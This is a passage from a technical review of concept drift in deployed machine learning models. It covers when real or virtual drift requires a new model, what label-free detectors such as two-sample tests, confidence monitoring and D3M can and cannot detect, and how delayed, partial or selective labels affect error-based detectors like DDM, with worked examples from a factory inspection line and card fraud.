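In the first month, the factory makes only thin parts. A line that puts hot parts on the faulty side and cool parts on the other gets every part right. In the second month, the factory makes only thick parts, and the same line gets every part wrong. P(Y|X) hasn't changed, since thin parts were always faulty when hot and thick parts were always faulty when cool. But the best straight line now has cool parts on the faulty side, so the avoidable error has gone from zero to 100%.

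*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern, known as the XOR problem, to prove that virtual drift can force a linear model to change. The same happens in less extreme cases. A straight line fitted to a curve favours the regions where most of the data lies, so the best line changes when the data moves along the curve. A standard remedy, which the credit-scoring paper traces to Shimodaira (2000), is to give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new inputs.

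Refitting such a model can make it less accurate on the old inputs. The new line for thick parts would fail on every thin part if the factory made them again. *TRACE* (2026) studies this risk with the example of a model that has to stay reliable for one hospital's existing patients after retraining on a shifted population. Even if P(Y|X) is the same for both groups, the new model's performance on the original patients can change unpredictably. The paper derives an upper limit on the size of that change from the distance between the two input distributions, the difference between the two models' outputs and the sampling error in each dataset.

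### When real drift means that the best model has changed

Hinder and colleagues also work out when real drift and a change in the best model coincide. They define model drift as the existence of two stretches of time for which no single model in the chosen class is close to the best on both. Their theorem states that a stream has real drift if and only if it has model drift, under these conditions:

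- There are two labels, 0 and 1, and the inputs are lists of numbers.
- The model outputs a probability, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the label.
- The model class is universal, which roughly means that it can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

The squared loss does much of the work. For any input, the output that minimises it is the true probability of label 1. If that probability changes, so does the best output, and a universal class contains a model close to it. If the probability stays the same for every input, one function is the best at all times, whatever happens to P(X). (The printed proof has "virtual" in several places where the argument requires "real".)

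The theorem fails for the 0-or-1 loss. When A's fault rate rises from 5% to 20%, a classifier that only accepts or rejects parts needs no change. But if a model estimates the probability of a fault, its estimate should rise from 0.05 to 0.20. If the estimate stays at 0.05, the model's average squared loss on A parts is 0.15², or 0.0225, higher than necessary. So whether this drift calls for a new model depends on how the factory uses the output. For example, the outdated estimate would matter if the factory used it to decide how many spares to pack.

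The example of the thin and thick parts shows why the model class has to be universal. A linear class isn't universal, and the best linear model in that example changes without any real drift. According to Hinder and colleagues, virtual drift can't cause model drift for decision trees or for nearest-neighbour methods, which label an item by its most similar stored examples, but it can for linear regression and for support vector machines, classifiers whose basic form also draws a straight boundary.

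Even for a flexible class of models, the theorem guarantees only that a model good at all times exists, not that training on the first month's data will find it. A decision tree trained only on thin parts has no evidence about thick ones.

Experiments by the same group support this. They took eight artificial datasets and three real ones, shuffled the real ones to remove any existing drift, and then added drift of a known kind. They created real drift by switching labels, and virtual drift by dividing the input space into regions with a random decision tree. They trained eight types of model and repeated everything 1,000 times. Virtual drift significantly reduced accuracy in almost every combination of model and dataset, including those with flexible models. The exceptions were two linear methods on one dataset, where the result was inconclusive.

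When models were trained on data from before and after a virtual drift, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods gained the most from the older data, while the linear methods gained nothing. This fits the theory, since only a flexible model can learn a second region of inputs without fitting the first less well. The experiments are weak evidence of how much virtual drift harms models in practice, because the researchers chose how far to move the inputs.

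Another theorem concerns retraining when the error rises. Suppose the lowest possible error stays constant and the training method gets arbitrarily close to it with enough data. Then retraining on enough data improves on the old model exactly when the old model's error has risen. This is because total error is the lowest possible error plus avoidable error, so if the lowest possible error is constant, any rise must be avoidable.

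If the lowest possible error changes, the model's total error can rise even though a new model wouldn't help, as with the 50/50 mix of alloys. The total can also stay the same when a new model would help. Suppose alloy B falls to 10% of parts and its fault rate falls to 45%. The model's error is still exactly 10% (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55), but most B parts are now sound, and a model that accepted them would have an error of 9%.

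### Which kind of drift does more damage in practice?

Cai and colleagues first tested their method on census data, using a drop in accuracy whose cause they had arranged. They trained a model to predict who has a job, using data from West Virginia and deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method correctly attributed a substantial part of the loss to a change in P(Y|X), because education was a hidden context. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

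In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method correctly identified P(X) as the cause. These tests are good evidence that the method can identify a known cause, but they can't show which causes are common.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest count and finds that real drift, a change in P(Y|X), is usually the main cause of lost accuracy. It applies the same method to five datasets on income, health insurance, house moves, taxi rides and road accidents. Most of the comparisons test a model trained in one state or city on data from another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs, and P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of those. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of pairs in which P(Y|X) was the main cause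 as 80%.

Missing inputs may be the reason P(Y|X) changes, and one case supports this. An income model's performance dropped 10.3 points when it moved from California to Puerto Rico, and the change in P(Y|X) accounted for 89% of the drop. Adding each person's English proficiency as an input reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same input made no significant difference in South Dakota, so which input is missing depends on where the model is used.

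These comparisons are mostly between places, though. Only one of the seven featured settings compares different times, using health insurance coverage in New York from 2010 to 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and only 13% of the fall came from P(Y|X). Liu and colleagues remark that changes in the inputs were prominent only in their comparisons over time. A model deployed on a data stream usually stays in one place while time passes, so this small part of their evidence may be more relevant to it than the 169 pairs, and it points to virtual drift instead. The 8-point threshold may also favour real drift, because there is no limit to the damage real drift can do.

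*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers a larger sample of 7,650 shifts in three census tasks, but these are also all between places, so it doesn't fill this gap. It also notes that changes in P(X) are the main kind of shift in work on images and language. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because people usually assign those labels by looking at the image or text, so the input contains most of what determines the label.

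*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a different pattern across 15 tasks, where the loss of performance was strongly related to changes in P(Y). Label shift usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), so this result doesn't show how much of the loss came from virtual drift and how much from real drift.

An average can also hide the effects of both kinds of drift at once. Singh and colleagues moved a health insurance model from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average. They then looked for subgroups in which either kind had done serious damage, and found some for each. Liu and colleagues had attributed 62% of the loss between the same two states to changes in P(Y|X), but they used a different model and different inputs.

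In a second study, Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. Much of the drop came from one input, the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. Once the researchers corrected this, the drop due to changes in P(X) was no longer statistically significant.

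A recording fault like this can look like a change in the population. Suppose the scanner on the inspection line starts to read one A part in ten as alloy B. The recorded share of alloy B rises from 20% to 28%, as it would if the factory used more of it. A real rise would increase the model's error from 10% to 12%, but the faulty scanner increases it to 17.2%, because the model now rejects 760 sound A parts a week. P(Y|X) has changed too, as only 51% of the parts recorded as B are faulty. Retraining wouldn't help, since "faulty" is still the better guess for parts recorded as B, but repairing the scanner would bring the error back to 10%.

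In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce both changes in the world and faults in the data pipeline on older data with known labels. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved their estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help. Studies that attribute every loss of performance to changes in P(X) or P(Y|X) may therefore mistake some broken data pipelines for drift in the world.

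Drift over time doesn't always make a model worse, either. *TabReD* (2024) tracks error on several industrial datasets, using disagreement among a group of neural networks as a rough measure of how far the data has shifted. The error rose with the shift on a home insurance dataset and a housing dataset, but seemed to fall as the shift grew on a loan default dataset. Disagreement among models can't show which distribution changed, so the improvement could come from real drift, like the rise in B's fault rate, or from virtual drift towards easier cases.

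Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, come closest to measuring avoidable error over time. They trained one model on last year's data and another on this year's, and tested both on this year's patients. They chose this comparison because tracking the old model's accuracy over time would have mixed avoidable error with changes in the difficulty of the task. Their data covers 242 health outcomes from 2015 to 2020, mostly for patients in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and yields 1,010 combinations of outcome and year.

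The newer model was clearly better than the year-old one for the whole population in 9.7% of those combinations. In 93.0%, it was clearly better for some group of patients that an algorithm picked out. The second figure is harder to interpret, because the algorithm could use the outcome to define the group, and a doctor doesn't know the outcome when the model makes its prediction.

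## Which changes can be detected without labels?

Many drift detectors use only inputs because labels, unlike inputs, cost money to obtain. Such a detector can pick up changes in P(X), but however well designed, it can't pick up real drift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

### The basic limit

A label-free test takes a batch of inputs, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, and either raises an alarm or doesn't. It may also use the deployed model, stored data from earlier and random numbers. All of these either exist before the batch arrives or follow from the inputs, so the inputs alone fix the probability of an alarm. Call that probability a(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>). Over all the batches that might arrive,

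probability of an alarm = sum over all batches of P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) × a(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

This formula contains no labels, so its value stays the same if real drift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. A test that raises false alarms in 5% of weeks without drift will also raise an alarm in 5% of the weeks after such a drift. This is true for every batch size, so more data doesn't help. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a world in which all cats suddenly count as dogs and all dogs as cats. The photographs stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from them alone.

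Strictly, the argument requires the distribution of whole batches to stay the same, not just P(X). If alloy B still makes up 20% of parts but starts to arrive in long runs, a test that uses the order of the parts could detect the change. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, draws this distinction and states the limit in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The chance of a correct alarm can exceed the chance of a false one by at most the distance between the old and new distributions of batches, so if that distance is zero, the alarm is no better than chance.

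Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, worked out which changes an observer without labels could detect. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, reproduce the answer as a table:

| | Conditional label distribution changes | Conditional label distribution stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution changes | Observable | Observable |
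| Input distribution stays the same | Unobservable | No drift |

Mixed drift, in the top left cell, is only partly "observable". A label-free test can show that the mix of alloys has changed, but not whether the fault rates changed with it. Suppose the alloys become 50/50. A new model would gain nothing if both fault rates stayed the same, but the avoidable error would be 10 points if A's fault rate also rose to 60%. The inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so any label-free test raises an alarm equally often.

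### Comparing old and new inputs

The most direct label-free method is a two-sample test on the inputs. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that most such detectors share. The detector compares a reference window of older data with a window of the most recent data, sometimes after summarising each one, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The test assumes that the reference window comes from a stable period. Larger windows make the result less sensitive to noise but delay the alarm, and none of the papers reviewed in the survey explained how to choose a size that would capture one stable concept.

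The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common choice for a single numerical input. For every possible value, it calculates the share of items at or below that value in each window, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With many inputs, an analyst can run one test on each and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. But separate tests miss changes in how the inputs relate to each other. Suppose half of all parts are thin and half are cast hot, independently of thickness. If the process changes so that all the thin parts, and only those, are cast hot, both shares are still one half.

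Other measures compare all the inputs together. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar items are within each window with how similar they are across the two. Earth mover's distance is the least total movement that would turn one sample into the other. To estimate how large such a distance gets by chance, analysts often pool the two windows, split the pool at random many times and measure the distance after each split. This is slow on large samples.

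Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, reduce the computing time by splitting the data into small batches. They measure the distance from each batch of training data to a batch of reference data and to a batch of new data, then use a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. For maximum mean discrepancy, this is faster by a factor of roughly the number of reshuffles times the number of batches. The batches must also be independent of each other, and batches of consecutive parts from one furnace might not be.

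Harmless virtual drift sets off all of these tests, and more data makes the problem worse. In an ordinary week of 10,000 parts, the share of alloy B varies around 20% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If the true share rose to 22%, a test would almost certainly raise an alarm, although the model's error would rise only from 10% to 10.5%, an unavoidable increase. A fall to 18% would set off the same alarm while lowering the error to 9.5%. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply chain models, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the results mattered in operation.

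### Training a classifier to tell old from new

An analyst can also compare two windows with a classifier instead of a distance measure. The analyst marks the items in one window "old" and those in the other "new", trains the classifier on some of them to tell the two apart, and tests it on the rest. If the windows are the same size and come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time. The Discriminative Drift Detector, which Lukats and colleagues tested, uses this method and raises an alarm when the classifier's performance exceeds a set threshold.

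If the mix of alloys A and B goes from 80/20 to 50/50, the best strategy is to call every A part old and every B part new. This is right for 80% of the old parts and 50% of the new ones, or 65% overall. The score is the same whether A's fault rate has stayed at 5% or risen to 60%. If the fault rate rises but the mix doesn't change, the score is 50%, as it is with no drift.

This method works well with many inputs if the classifier can learn the difference from the data in the two windows. But the classifier will use any difference it can find. If the inputs include a serial number that goes up over time, it can tell the two windows apart with 100% accuracy even when the parts are otherwise identical.

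### Confidence and disagreement

A change in an input that the model doesn't use can't affect its predictions, but it can still set off a two-sample test. Confidence tests avoid this by monitoring the model's output. Suppose the inspection model assigns 95% confidence to its prediction that A parts are sound and 70% to its prediction that B parts are faulty. The detector compares the distribution of these confidence scores in the old and new windows.

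Sethi and Kantardzic use a variant in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017). They track margin density, the share of inputs that fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain. In tests on six datasets with induced drift and four from cybersecurity, the method raised far fewer false alarms than detectors that compare inputs, and it performed comparably to a detector with all the labels.

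The method assumes that a model becomes less confident when it becomes less accurate. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) describes two ways this can fail. A model may remain confident after a drift, so its mistakes trigger no alarm, or it may be unsure when there has been no drift, which leads to unnecessary retraining. The new furnace could easily cause overconfidence, because a model that learned a rising fault rate between 700 and 750 degrees may be most confident at 850, where it has no data.

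Harmless drift can also set off a confidence test. If the alloy mix shifts to 50/50, average confidence falls from 90% to 82.5%, and the test would raise an alarm even though no better model exists.

Another approach is to monitor disagreement between models. Gomes (2021), in *Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, describes a version in which a "teacher" model is trained on labelled data and a "student" model is trained to reproduce the teacher's predictions. After deployment, both models process each new input, and the detector raises an alarm if they start to disagree more often. *STUDD* (2021) develops this method and evaluates it on 19 benchmark streams.

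The assumption is that models which agree on familiar inputs will tend to disagree on inputs where the teacher is unreliable. The method gives a false alarm if the inputs move into a region where the teacher is right and only the student is wrong. It gives no alarm if both models are wrong in the same way. On the inspection line, a student could copy the teacher's two answers perfectly and would then keep agreeing with it however the fault rates changed.

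### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to detect harmful drift specifically. Its method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), is meant to raise an alarm only when a change in inputs has increased the model's error. It doesn't need the training data after deployment, which is useful if that data consists of patient records.

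The idea is that many different models fit the training data about equally well. If they also agree on the new inputs, the training data probably gave enough evidence to predict those inputs. If some of them contradict the deployed model on many new inputs, its predictions there are in doubt. The method has three stages:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer is Bayesian, meaning that it gives a range of plausible scores for each label instead of a single score. The deployed model predicts the label with the highest average probability.
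2. Take a batch of old inputs that the network didn't train on. For each input, draw a set of scores at random from the plausible range and use them to draw a label. Count how often these labels differ from the deployed model's predictions. Do this 5,000 times and keep the highest disagreement rate. Then repeat the whole process for 1,000 batches, to learn how high this maximum usually gets.
3. After deployment, calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10%, say, of the values from the second stage.

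If nothing has drifted, the false alarm rate should be about 10%. Nguyen and colleagues analyse what happens after a drift using an idealised version that searches every model in a given class whose error on the old data is below a set limit. The practical version only samples from plausible models, and may include some that don't meet the limit. The analysis assumes that there are two labels and that each input has exactly one correct label.

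They call a shift "deteriorating" if at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed model more often on new inputs than on old ones. Write D<sub>old</sub> and D<sub>new</sub> for the highest disagreement rates that any of the models reaches on the old and new distributions, and α for the chosen false alarm rate. They prove three results:

- If the shift isn't deteriorating, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.
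- If the shift is deteriorating and D<sub>new</sub> is greater than D<sub>old</sub>, the chance of an alarm approaches 1, given enough training data and enough new inputs. A larger rise in disagreement takes fewer new inputs to detect.
- If the shift is deteriorating but D<sub>new</sub> is no greater than D<sub>old</sub>, the chance of an alarm is only of the order of α, however many new inputs arrive.

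The last of these can happen when one alternative model disagrees with the deployed model more on the new inputs than on the old ones, but a different alternative disagreed even more on the old inputs. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer alternatives fit the old data as well as it does.

These results are about disagreement, but the operator cares about error. Nguyen and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the correct label for each input never changes, which rules out real drift. If the class of models also includes the true labelling, a rise in error implies a deteriorating shift, because the true labelling is a model in that class that now disagrees with the deployed one more often.

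Nguyen and colleagues prove the converse, that more disagreement implies more error, only under a condition that no actual shift can meet. The disagreement rate must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions and ε is the permitted error on old data. But a disagreement rate is the probability of a set of inputs, so it can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ. The guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't cover a shift where other models disagree with the deployed model and the deployed model is right. They note that with very complex models, most shifts count as deteriorating.

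They tested D3M on three shifts that are known to harm a model's accuracy. The first two columns below are for heart disease patients at different hospitals and a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and the last is for slides of lymph node tissue from another hospital. The figures give the share of 50-item batches that set off an alarm, so higher is better:

| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
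|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier for old and new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 27% | 5% | 69% |

Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, has to train extra models on the original training data during monitoring. The deep ensemble compares the uncertainty of independently trained networks on old and new inputs. The new photographs differ only subtly from the old ones, and the methods that compare inputs directly did no better than chance on them. With batches of 200, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts in all three datasets.

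D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart disease batches in the table. The averages also leave out runs with a false alarm rate of 10% or more on old data. An operator could apply that filter before deployment. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings partly by how well those settings detected the shift, which an operator can't do before the drift happens.

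They then used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data up to mid-2017 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years up to 2021, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Accuracy fell clearly as that share grew, and every method detected the change. These results are good evidence that D3M can ignore some harmless drift, but they don't show whether it can detect pure real drift, because age is an input and the older groups therefore had a different P(X).

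### Experiments with known real drift

Solozobov tested pure real drift using 1.37 million loans that Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default. Four label-free measures tracked changes in the model's scores, inputs, prediction uncertainty and confidence. Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards, and left the inputs unchanged. None of the four measures changed at all in any year.

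This had to happen, since none of the measures uses the outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check that no label information had leaked into the monitoring. Two other scenarios confirm that mixed drift looks the same as a change in inputs alone. Both added the same random noise to the borrowers' incomes and to two other inputs, but only one also reversed outcomes. All four measures gave identical readings in both. (Adding noise to an income without changing the outcome also alters P(Y|X), as Solozobov acknowledges, so neither scenario is purely virtual.)

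The results without artificial drift may be more worrying for an operator. The measure of input change was already at twice its alarm threshold in 2009, and all four measures were above their thresholds every year from 2012, so from then on their alarms couldn't have alerted anyone to a new problem. Solozobov calls the setup a stress test, because a lender would normally update a model several times in ten years.

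Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, found the same pattern in about 590,000 online payments. The combined monitor detected drift in every period when the inputs changed, whether or not the labels also changed, but never when only the labels changed.

Sanderink ran a similar comparison on photographs, combining the model's uncertainty about 10,000 images into one score. The score separated corrupted batches from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.955. AUROC is the probability that a drifted batch scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. When Sanderink changed the labels but kept the same images, the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

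Older comparisons of label-free detectors had trouble measuring success, because nobody knows exactly when most real streams drifted. Lukats and colleagues found 61 related papers, but only ten contained an algorithm that needed no labels, met their other technical requirements and was described fully enough to reproduce. They ran seven of these algorithms on 11 real streams and, depending on the measure of success, recommended the Discriminative Drift Detector, the Image-Based Drift Detector or Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood.

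Only one of the 11 streams had known drift times. They also measured the accuracy of a classifier running alongside the detector, but they acknowledge that on several streams this measure favours detectors that raise frequent alarms. The newer framework by Cerqueira and colleagues avoids this by adding artificial drift at known times to seven real streams. One kind of drift swaps class labels and leaves the inputs unchanged, so a detector that uses only inputs can't detect it at a rate higher than its false alarm rate.

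### Estimating error without labels

If P(Y|X) is fixed, an operator can detect a change in inputs and also use old labels, which are still valid, to estimate the model's current error.

One method is to reweight the old labelled items so that they match the new mix of inputs. Each old item gets the weight

w(x) = P<sub>new</sub>(x) / P<sub>old</sub>(x)

When the mix of alloys A and B changes from 80/20 to 50/50, each old A part gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each old B part gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. In the original week, the model made 400 mistakes on A parts and 600 on B parts. The weighted total is 400 × 0.625 + 600 × 2.5 = 1,750 mistakes in 10,000 parts, or an error of 17.5%. This is the correct error for the new mix, and the operator can calculate it without breaking any new parts.

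Reweighting needs old examples of every kind of input that now occurs. It can't estimate the error on an alloy the factory has never used, because P<sub>old</sub>(x) is zero. It is also unreliable for inputs that were rare in the old data. If alloy C grows from one part in 500 to 30% of production, each old C part gets a weight of 150, and a few parts with unusually high or low errors can distort the whole estimate.

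The other method uses the model's confidence and needs no stored examples. If the model's confidence about a part is 95%, its chance of being wrong should be 5%, and averaging these chances over all the new parts gives an estimate of the error. For the 50/50 mix, the estimate is again 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 17.5%. Solozobov names confidence-based performance estimation, from the company NannyML, as the main open-source tool of this kind.

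The confidence figures have to be calibrated, which usually means that the model is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and so on. When the mix of inputs changes, the figures also have to be right for each kind of input separately. Suppose the model made the same predictions but reported 90% confidence in all of them. It would have been perfectly calibrated on the original mix, where it was right 90% of the time. After the change to 50/50, its estimated error would still be 10%, but its true error would be 17.5%.

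Both methods fail without warning if P(Y|X) changes. Suppose A's fault rate rises from 5% to 60% and the mix of alloys stays at 80/20. Every weight is 1, so reweighting gives an estimated error of 10%. The model's confidence is still 95% on A parts and 70% on B parts, which also gives 10%. The true error is 54%. The operator expects 1,000 mistakes a week, as before, and gets 5,400. No amount of extra input data would correct the estimate, but the weekly tests would, because the model would be wrong on about 54 of the 100 random parts instead of about 10.

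The estimate depends on what the operator assumes, even when the inputs do change. Take the label shift in which the overall fault rate doubled from 18% to 36% and alloy A fell from 80% to 67.3% of parts. If the operator correctly assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed, the new fault rate q can be worked out from the share of alloy A. Alloy A makes up 22.2% of faulty parts and 92.7% of sound ones, so

0.673 = 0.222 × q + 0.927 × (1 − q)

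and q is 36%. If the operator assumes instead that P(Y|X) is fixed, the estimate is 0.673 × 0.05 + 0.327 × 0.70, or 26%. The record of alloys fits both assumptions equally well, so choosing between them takes labels or some knowledge of what caused the change.

### Does real drift usually change the inputs too?

Supporters of label-free detection can reply that pure real drift is a special case, because changes in the world that alter P(Y|X) will often alter P(X) as well. A detector could then use the change in inputs as a warning. Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, attribute a version of this point to Žliobaitė, who held that drift can be detected from unlabelled data if the changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) are related.

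Hidden contexts are a good reason to expect such a relation, since one hidden cause, such as a foundry cutting its prices, can change both distributions. The results for margin density also support the reply. On those datasets, a detector without labels matched one with labels, which could hardly have happened if the harmful changes had not affected the inputs.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) gives two further examples. One model works out a device's location from radio signals, and the other identifies faults in wireless links. After deployment, new locations or new kinds of fault bring new signal patterns, which changes P(X). These patterns overlap with the old ones, which changes P(Y|X).

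One of their detectors treats the deployed model's most confident predictions on new data as true labels. It continues training a second model on them, and raises an alarm if that model's performance during training differs enough from its performance on the original data. Their two detectors achieved F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on the location task and 0.80 to 1.00 on the link task. The F1 score is high only if most alarms are correct and most drifts cause an alarm. These are strong results, but the researchers studied a type of drift that almost has to change the inputs, and they don't show how common that type is elsewhere.

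Sanderink's results on share prices are less encouraging. One model ranked up to 100 American companies connected with AI, and a second predicted how wrong each ranking would be. These predictions were useful for individual shares, but their average over all the shares identified the days when the whole strategy was failing with an AUROC of only about 0.55. An index based on how well past rankings had turned out scored 0.72. A real model therefore failed without giving a usable label-free warning. This doesn't prove that the inputs were unchanged, because share prices move together and 100 related shares contain much less information than 100 independent ones.

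Solozobov notes that fraudsters can change their methods while imitating the statistical profile of legitimate payments. If they succeed, the fraud rate among ordinary-looking payments rises, but P(X) hardly changes.

An operator needs labels to find out whether the two distributions usually change together. The factory could check its old test results to see how often fault rates changed when the mix of alloys changed. If fault rates nearly always changed too, an alarm about the alloys would be a good reason to test more parts. But that pattern could change, for instance if a foundry altered its process but not its prices, and the record of alloys would not show it.

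## How do late and missing labels affect drift detection?

A detector that compares predictions with true labels can find real drift even when the inputs stay the same. But it can't detect the drift until labels arrive, and it can't detect drift in kinds of items that are never labeled.

### Delayed, partial, costly and selective labels

Labels can be scarce in several ways, often at once. One is delay, when labels arrive some time after the prediction. If borrowers' behaviour changes this year, a lender's labels won't reflect the change until the new loans have had time to default.

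Labels are partial if some items never get one. Alencar and colleagues describe a missing label as one with an infinite delay, which is convenient for definitions, but late and missing labels have different practical effects. The operator eventually gets all the evidence if every label comes three weeks late, but only ever gets 1% of it if the other 99% of labels never come.

Labels are costly if somebody has to pay for each one, as with the 5-dollar tests on the inspection line. The operator can then choose which items to label, and how many, up to the label budget.

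Labels are selective if the model's decisions determine which items get one. For example, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose the factory tests only the parts that its classifier rejects, since it would scrap those anyway. All of them contain alloy B, and the model is wrong about 30% of them. If alloy A's fault rate then rises from 5% to 60%, the model's true error rises from 10% to 54%, but the error among the tested parts stays at 30%, however many rejected parts the factory tests.

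Guessed labels can be used in place of late or missing ones. Kuncheva and Sánchez, in *Nearest Neighbour Classifiers for Streaming Data with Delayed Labelling*, tried this on 28 datasets without drift, using two methods that label an item by its most similar stored examples. Guessing labels until the true ones arrived helped one method but not the other. Guesses are even less useful for drift detection, because a guess based on old labels will tend to repeat the mistakes that the detector is supposed to find.

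### Card fraud

Banks face all of these problems when they look for card fraud. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how one fraud detection system worked in the 2010s. They also test models on more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent.

A model ranks each day's payments by risk, and investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards, which gives the bank a few labels quickly. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The other labels depend on cardholders, who may take weeks to notice a fraud and dispute it. If nobody complains within a set time, the bank records the payment as genuine, so a fraud that nobody notices gets the wrong label. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that all these slower labels arrive after seven days.

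The delay did some harm. A model with complete labels for the latest week did better than one with complete labels for eight days that ended a week earlier. No bank could get the first model's labels, since investigators can't check every payment, but the comparison suggests that payments drifted within a week.

The investigators' quick labels are recent but cover only payments that already looked suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on these labels and another on the late ones, then averaged their estimates. The combined model found more frauds among the 100 cards than a single model trained on both sets of labels. The model trained only on investigators' labels was also good at picking the riskiest cards, but it was by far the worst at ranking payments as a whole.

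They also tried to correct for the selection by weighting each payment in inverse proportion to its chance of being checked. This made the model worse, because the payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be checked, so the correction reduced their influence. Reweighting did work in a separate trial where the labelled payments were a random selection of those above 500 euros.

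Selective labels can also mislead anyone who monitors the model. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give an example in which investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of that day's 50 fraudulent ones. Only 40% of the alerts are correct, although the model has found 80% of the fraudulent cards. If there were twice as many fraudulent cards and the model still found 80% of them, 80% of the alerts would be correct. In the real data, the share of correct alerts peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards. A fall in that share may mean only that there is less fraud to find.

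### Detectors that watch errors

When the labels come from a random sample, the simplest detectors look for a rise in the average 0-or-1 loss over the labelled items. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* surveys many detectors that monitor a model's performance in this way.

One of the best known is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and three colleagues published in 2004. After i labelled items, let p<sub>i</sub> be the share that the model got wrong. The standard deviation of that share is

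s<sub>i</sub> = √[p<sub>i</sub> × (1 − p<sub>i</sub>) / i]

DDM keeps the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub>. It then applies two rules:

- It gives a warning when p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub>.
- It raises an alarm when p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> reaches p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>.

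After an alarm, the operator replaces the model and the label count restarts from zero. With the usual setting, the detector cannot raise an alarm before the thirtieth label.

DDM gets slower to detect drift the longer a model has worked well, because old results dilute the new ones. If the inspection model has been wrong on 100 of its first 1,000 labelled parts, s is 0.0095 and the alarm level is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0095, or about 0.128. If the error then jumps to 17.5%, the running error rate plus s reaches that level after roughly 355 more labels, ignoring chance variation. After 10,000 labels at 10% error, the alarm level would be only 0.109, but the same jump would take about 880 labels to reach it.

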